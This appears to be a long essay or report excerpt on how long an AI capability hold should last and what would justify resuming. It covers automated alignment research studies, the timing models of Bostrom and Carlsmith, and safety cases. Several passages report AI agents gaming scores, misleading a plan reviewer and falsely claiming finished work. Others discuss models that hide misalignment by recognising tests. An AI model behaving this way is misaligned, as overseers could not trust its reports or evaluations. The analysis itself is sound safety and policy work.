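| Check | What more AI systems can do | What they cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Rebuild many experiments at once | Training runs, if chips are scarce |
| Proof | Write proofs that a program verifies | People deciding whether the theorem covers what they care about |
| Audit of code, data or a model | Search more places in parallel | Finding faults that all the auditors overlook |
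| Tests of behaviour in long tasks | Run many tasks at once | The length of each task |
| Monitoring in real use | Read more of the records | Months or years of work alongside people |
| Prediction about stronger systems | Produce arguments and study trends | Observation, which has to wait until the hold ends |

Ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If a model completes n trials without failing, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that it fails in fewer than one task in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each task takes a week, 1,000 copies of the model would finish the trials in 30 weeks, and 30,000 copies would finish in one. Adding more copies would not reduce the time below a week, but running the model faster could, unless the task involves waiting for people or other machines.

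Chen and colleagues expect the length of experiments to matter more as the problems get harder. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took only half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a system works for days. They suggest training an AI system to predict which methods will work, so that researchers can run the long experiments on the best candidates.

### What AI researchers have managed so far

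Chen and colleagues' study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, shows what AI researchers can do when scoring is quick. For each of the ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote down each method before seeing its result, and shared their results on a forum. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or see the test questions. A separate program scored every trained model and disqualified those that had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

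The comparison with people covered seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and differed only by measurement noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues accept that selecting the best attempt inflates the agents' figure, and suggest dividing the work so that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. An agent costs about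 $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

A smaller experiment in the same study more closely resembles the chain from one agent to the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. So a weaker system can do a good part of this work on a somewhat stronger one, at least for failures that people have already named and can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

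They also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the agents and the reviewer and confirmed the suspected cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

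AI agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' versions on the conference's six-point scale. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

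The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about what to conclude from the results. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a problem, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults.

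The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, judged the work rather better than the agents did. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it didn't make the serious faults stand out from the minor ones, and it usually called for a weak rejection where the experts saw no case for publication. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer who rejected everything would have the same record, since neither paper deserved to pass. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Anyone hoping to use AI reviewers during a hold would need to test them on good papers as well as bad ones.

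Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading, and some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A larger test, *Into the Unknown* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Scientists proposed follow-ups to existing papers and listed the conditions each had to meet. Agents readily produced work that looked like a follow-up, but none of it met the scientists' standard. Research that only looks finished would increase the checkers' backlog without advancing knowledge.

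*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns against reading too much into such results, because an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would do. The paper found tests that researchers had repeated on later models, and these showed large gains. In one study of ten models, however, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

The failures in open-ended work do not show that a plateau would fail, because a plateau at the level of skilled researchers would begin with systems that have better judgement. But if judgement is the last skill AI systems develop, a developer that stopped slightly too early would have many AIs capable of engineering and would still need people to interpret the experiments.

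### Failures that tests may miss

Kokotajlo expects alignment to take a long time partly because failures can stay hidden. A misaligned system that understood its situation could conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. If a model would misbehave in 10 percent of real situations, but recognised 95 percent of tests and behaved well in those, testers would see a failure rate of 0.5 percent.

Models seem to be getting harder to test without their knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated using a conference's review criteria, partly because the researchers think that hiding a test from capable models is becoming infeasible. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware of being tested. Such a method could improve the model's scores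 without improving how it behaves elsewhere.

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the better ways to catch one that behaves well only in tests. When Anthropic argued for its audits in 2025, it assumed that models would not become able to do much more reasoning without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra can apparently solve hard mathematics problems with no written reasoning, which makes that assumption less safe. Alexander thinks developers under Plan A would keep reasoning readable because they would no longer be racing. A hold could require this, though the systems would get somewhat less research done.

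Some evidence supports the other side. When Anthropic set out its approach, thorough testing before release could have caught essentially every case of misalignment it had seen arise in ordinary training. Several auditing methods had also uncovered facts about a model that ordinary behavioural tests did not easily show. But people can count only the cases they eventually discover, so the count would leave out a model that successfully hid its aims.

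### How long it might take

Estimates of the time needed range from about a year to several decades. They depend heavily on who does the work.

| Source | Who would do the research | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* | People whom AI makes about ten times as productive | At least 1 year, preferably 2 or 3 |
| OpenAI's 2023 plan | People and roughly human-level AI | 4 years for the core technical problems |
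| Kokotajlo | A billion aligned human-level systems, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person | A few years |
| Alexander | Billions of systems at the level of top experts | About 10 years, or longer if needed |
| Kokotajlo | People alone | Probably more than 10 years |
| Scher and colleagues | People, perhaps with enhanced intelligence | Possibly several decades |

Some of these figures are forecasts and others are recommended lengths for the hold. None comes from a measurement, so the table mostly shows how far opinions differ.

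Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough, even with expert AI help, and that the work will probably take more than a year. He thinks a decade might be enough, but only if people first produce human-level AI researchers that are really aligned and do not deceive them. He finds it plausible that a billion such systems could then finish within a few years.

A shortage of labour would not explain those years. A billion systems working at 100 times human speed do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one year, so within months they would supply the tens of billions that Alexander expects Plan A to use. Extra researchers cannot remove most of Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting a longer wait. Developers may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reconsider, and repeat training runs with a different design. The way people build AI may also change more than once,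 and a safe design may need longer training than an unsafe one.

He is pessimistic overall because he doubts that the world will allow anything like this much time. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is unsure for a different reason. According to Reed (2026), Irving thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work once AI surpasses human level.

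## How long to hold, and what would justify resuming

Estimates of how long alignment research needs run from about a year to several decades, but a hold should not necessarily last until the research is finished. While developers wait, people die of diseases that more advanced AI might cure, and pandemics and nuclear war remain possible. Another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from advanced AI by more than the risk it adds.

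This rule applies to each year separately. The first year of a hold may remove a lot of risk because researchers fix the easiest problems early, while the tenth may remove almost none. A hold can therefore be well worth starting and still go on too long.

### Bostrom's case for a short pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence if only people alive now count, leaving future generations to later work. He compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

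Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, which he treats as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. He also assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If success added only 20 years, that threshold would fall to 33 percent.

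Developers can also wait while safety work reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before a launch, m₁ the chance after a successful one, p₀ the initial risk that a launch kills everyone, and r the continuous rate at which that risk shrinks. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] years,

or immediately if the result is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

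| Yearly cut in AI risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk falls fast, the work is soon done, and if it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves too little to be worthwhile.

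Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. It grows to 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. It drops to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good, and rises again to 1.1 years if extra years matter less to people who already have many.

Bostrom argues that the best time to pause is after developers have a system capable of a full launch but before they scale it up fully or release it widely. He expects moderate safety progress until such a system exists, then a burst lasting weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Fast progress might continue for about a year, then slow down over several more. He concludes that the best pause usually lasts months or a few years, and that in many of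 his scenarios developers should move faster until they have such a system.

This supports a late pause, like the one in Plan C, more than a long plateau. But the burst of progress is an assumption, and as in Plan C, the pause works only if control still works at that level.

Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote it in support of acceleration despite its disclaimers. A reply defended studying the interests of existing people as one part of a fuller moral view, but did not endorse that stance all things considered.

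### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith accepts that delay does harm but thinks Bostrom's figure for it, 2.5 percent, is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. He says he has not fully worked out why the two figures differ.

Much of the difference comes from treating the chance of death as constant. Fewer than 2.5 percent of people now alive will die next year because most are far from old age, but their yearly death rate will rise as they grow older. At a constant 0.75 percent, they would live another 133 years on average, which is far too long. Carlsmith's figure therefore suits a delay of a few years, but it understates how many people now alive would die during a delay of several decades.

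Carlsmith's larger objection is that ignoring future people would be "a morally glaring omission". If the survival of civilisation matters most, the drawback of delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys it in the meantime. He puts this at about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would remove all these dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

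Binder (2021) had earlier applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent. Counting future generations therefore justifies longer delays without making every risk unacceptable.

### A simplified example

Suppose that resuming leads straight to superintelligence, and that resuming today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that every two years of checking halves this risk, and that a successful launch would end all the dangers of waiting. Real development would have more steps, perhaps with a hold at each, and nobody can measure the risk this precisely.

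| Year of the hold | AI risk at start of year | AI risk at end of year | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14.1% | 5.9 points |
| 3 | 10% | 7.1% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 7.1% | 5% | 2.1 points |
| 6 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 point |
| 7 | 2.5% | 1.8% | 0.7 points |
| 12 | 0.44% | 0.31% | 0.13 points |
| 13 | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.09 points |

If each year of waiting loses 2.5 percent, delay is worthwhile for about 3 years. At 0.75 percent it is worthwhile for about 6 years, and at 0.1 percent for about 12. Bostrom's full formula gives 3.2 years for the 2.5 percent case, because it also accounts for the small chance of death after a launch and the possibility that the launch fails.

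The choice of figure changes the remaining AI risk even more than it changes the length of the hold. Even if two people agreed on every fact about the AI system, the one who used 2.5 percent would resume with about a 7 percent chance that the AI would kill everyone, while the one who used 0.1 percent would wait until that chance was about 0.3 percent.

### When a hold should be longer or shorter

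With H as the number of years it takes to halve the AI risk, and m as the yearly cost of waiting, delay pays for about

H × log₂(0.69 × p₀ / (H × m)) years.

| Assumptions | Waiting costs 2.5% a year | 0.75% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| AI risk halves only every 6 years | None | 10 years | 27 years |
| Waiting costs twice as much | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
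| Waiting costs half as much | 5 years | 8 years | 14 years |

Slower checking makes waiting pointless from the start if the cost of delay is 2.5 percent a year, but it makes a longer hold worthwhile at the lower costs.

If checking stalls completely, the rule has to account for possible later advances as well as the next year's progress. Suppose progress stops after two years, with the AI risk at 10 percent. Another year would remove no risk, but an advance ten years later would halve it. Waiting for that advance would remove 5 percentage points of AI risk and add about 1 point of other risk at 0.1 percent a year, 7 at 0.75 percent, or 22 at 2.5 percent. The wait would be justified only at the lowest of these rates. Before resuming, people would therefore need to know why checking had stalled and whether more checkers or a different method could restart it.

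A hold can also become more dangerous as it goes on. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that the world may face higher risks while it waits than it does today, for instance if existing AI helps more people make biological weapons. Bostrom also thinks any sudden change in death rates around that time would probably be an increase. In the example, if other existential risks rose from 0.1 to 1 percent a year, further delay would stop being worthwhile after about 6 years instead of 12.

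The agreement behind the hold might collapse too. If the chance of this were 5 percent a year, and the rush that followed added 30 percentage points to the AI risk, each year of waiting would add another 1.5 points of risk. Together with the original 0.1 percent, this would shorten the hold from 12 years to about 4. A government could use the same numbers to argue for strengthening the agreement, which would lower the risk without an early launch.

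If existing AI already brings most of the benefits, people lose less by waiting. Geoffrey Irving told Reed that there is a "massive product overhang", meaning that people have barely begun to learn what existing models can do. He expects enormous economic growth even if all training of new models stopped, and thinks people would still be finding better uses ten years later. He admits that stronger models would do more, better and probably more cheaply, but he prefers having time to improve safety.

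Growth doesn't necessarily reduce deaths. Bostrom expects systems just below the launch level to produce medical gains slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. Irving's argument therefore applies more directly to the economic cost of a hold, which the example leaves out. If the existing systems did halve the number of deaths that waiting causes, delay would be worthwhile for two more years.

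### The power needed to enforce a long hold

Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power. A national regulator can control the aircraft industry without building aircraft itself, but he sees no equally neutral body between rival countries. Governments might instead merge their AI projects into one, or the strongest country might impose the rules, perhaps by using AI to gain military superiority. Whoever enforced the hold could then also control the most powerful systems.

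Inspectors can look for large data centres without watching everyone, but they would eventually have to watch researchers too as algorithms improve. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research much scarier than controls on computing power. A hold might therefore start with inspections of a few hundred sites and later require monitoring ordinary laboratories and homes.

Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI from companies to armed forces, with less transparency and a higher risk of AI-assisted coups. He also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to expect to live for decades more, each new group may prefer to leave the launch to its successors.

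These dangers should count toward the yearly risk of waiting. If enforcement added a 0.2 percent chance each year of a permanent dictatorship, and people considered such a dictatorship as bad as extinction, the 12-year hold in the example would shrink to about 9 years. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and Carlsmith notes that a hold might give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. He suggests limiting abuse by dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and giving their powers an expiry date.

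### What a developer would have to show

Release criteria are the conditions that developers must meet before capabilities may rise again. One way to set them is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The context matters because a model that is safe in a sealed test environment may not be safe with internet access.

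On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

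OpenAI's pauses that summer show why the wording of the conditions for resuming matters. Some work involving Astra had a fairly clear condition. According to OpenAI, the work remained on hold until it moved to environments that met a new security standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was waiting partly for "more evidence of alignment". That phrase sets no threshold, so two people could disagree about whether the same results met the condition.

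A safety case for ending a plateau would have to cover a system that does not exist yet. The developer would state how much more capable the next model should be, which alignment findings its safeguards depend on, and who had checked each one. The developer would also explain why those findings should still hold at the next level, and what would contain the model if they did not. Finally, it would estimate how much another six months of checking would reduce the risk, because a regulator could not otherwise tell whether more delay was worthwhile.

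OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold should concern whether people can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8, for example, is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

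Perplexity is easy to measure but would make a weak release criterion. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity values because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

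### Who would judge the case

Developers largely judge their own safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass safety reviews both before moving from research to internal use and before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These people know the systems well, but their company benefits from a favourable decision.

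Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed with development that might kill everyone until a neutral third party had certified that the development met clear safety standards. He thinks the company's safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A regulator within one country could examine the case while keeping the company's secrets, which avoids the difficulty rival countries have in approving each other's models.

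Technical experts can estimate the risk, but how much to accept is a political question. In the example, one judge could justify resuming at 7 percent and another only at 0.3 percent, based on the same evidence. Elderly or seriously ill people have more reason than healthy young people to want an early launch, and future generations have no vote. Binder worries that selfish decision-makers would accept bigger gambles than humanity should. OpenAI says that whether to let AI improve itself autonomously should depend partly on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. An elected government could set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and leave independent examiners to decide whether a developer was within it. That would make it harder to relax the standard after seeing an attractive new model.

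### Why neither proof nor an end date is enough

Some supporters of restraint would hold AI capabilities at their current level until researchers had a formal proof of safety or almost every expert agreed that it was safe to resume. A strict standard is harder to weaken under commercial pressure than a promise to be careful. But a proof covers only the properties that people wrote down, and its assumptions may not hold in the real world.

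Carlsmith also objects that such standards don't account for the risks of waiting. In the example, cutting the AI risk from 0.3 to 0.03 percent would take another 6.6 years. Even if other risks were only 0.1 percent a year, the wait would add almost 0.7 percentage points of those risks to remove less than 0.3 points of AI risk.

If the hold had a fixed end date, developers could wait for it to end, whatever the evidence showed. Suppose the risk from AI started at 20 percent, and governments set a six-year hold because they expected the risk to halve every two years, to 2.5 percent. If it actually halved every six years, they would let development resume at a risk of 10 percent. Companies would also know exactly when to have chips and new methods ready for a sudden advance.

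Bostrom compared a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to safety tests. In his model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. Under the responsive policy, developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which gives better results on average than a fixed date. But the tests mainly separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible. A system with a 20 percent risk would pass five independent tests in a row about 33 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk about 59 percent of the time. Passing all five is therefore only weak evidence that a system has the lower risk.

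Expiry dates can limit the power of whoever enforces the hold. Governments could let the enforcement powers expire every two years unless legislatures reviewed the evidence and renewed them. Developers would also need an approved safety case to raise capabilities. The expiry rule would keep the hold from continuing indefinitely by default, but a failed renewal vote could end it before the system was safe.

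### Signs that checking has caught up

A regulator could track the backlog of unchecked findings. A falling backlog could mean that checkers were keeping up, but it could also mean that they were working carelessly, that AI systems were approving one another's work, or that managers had struck difficult findings off the list. The regulator should therefore count the findings that the next model's safeguards depend on, and track how long people spend checking each one.

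Researchers could also record predictions about which alignment methods will work on each new permitted model, as they could with repeated holds. Correct predictions would be stronger evidence if the new models differed in design from the old ones. But even 20 correct predictions out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15 percent.

All the models in such a record would be below the ceiling, and Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human level. He told Reed that DeepMind trained its Sparrow model to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team later trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems, although it still behaved well on factual questions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not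 captured. OpenAI paused access and built new tests before allowing limited use again.

Another sign would be that few accepted findings later turn out to be wrong. Few errors will turn up if nobody rechecks old findings, so a separate team should recheck a random sample. If the team overturned 2 out of 100, the true share of false findings could still be about 6 percent. Errors that both teams tend to miss would make the share look too low, and planting known errors in the sample would only partly reveal this problem.

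If developers needed good figures to resume, they would have an incentive to improve the figures rather than the checking, so the regulator would have to collect the data itself and sometimes change what it measured. It would also need to track whether the figures were still improving. If they had stopped, another year of the same work would probably remove little risk. The case for resuming would then be strong if the figures were good, but if they were poor, developers would be resuming with methods that often failed.
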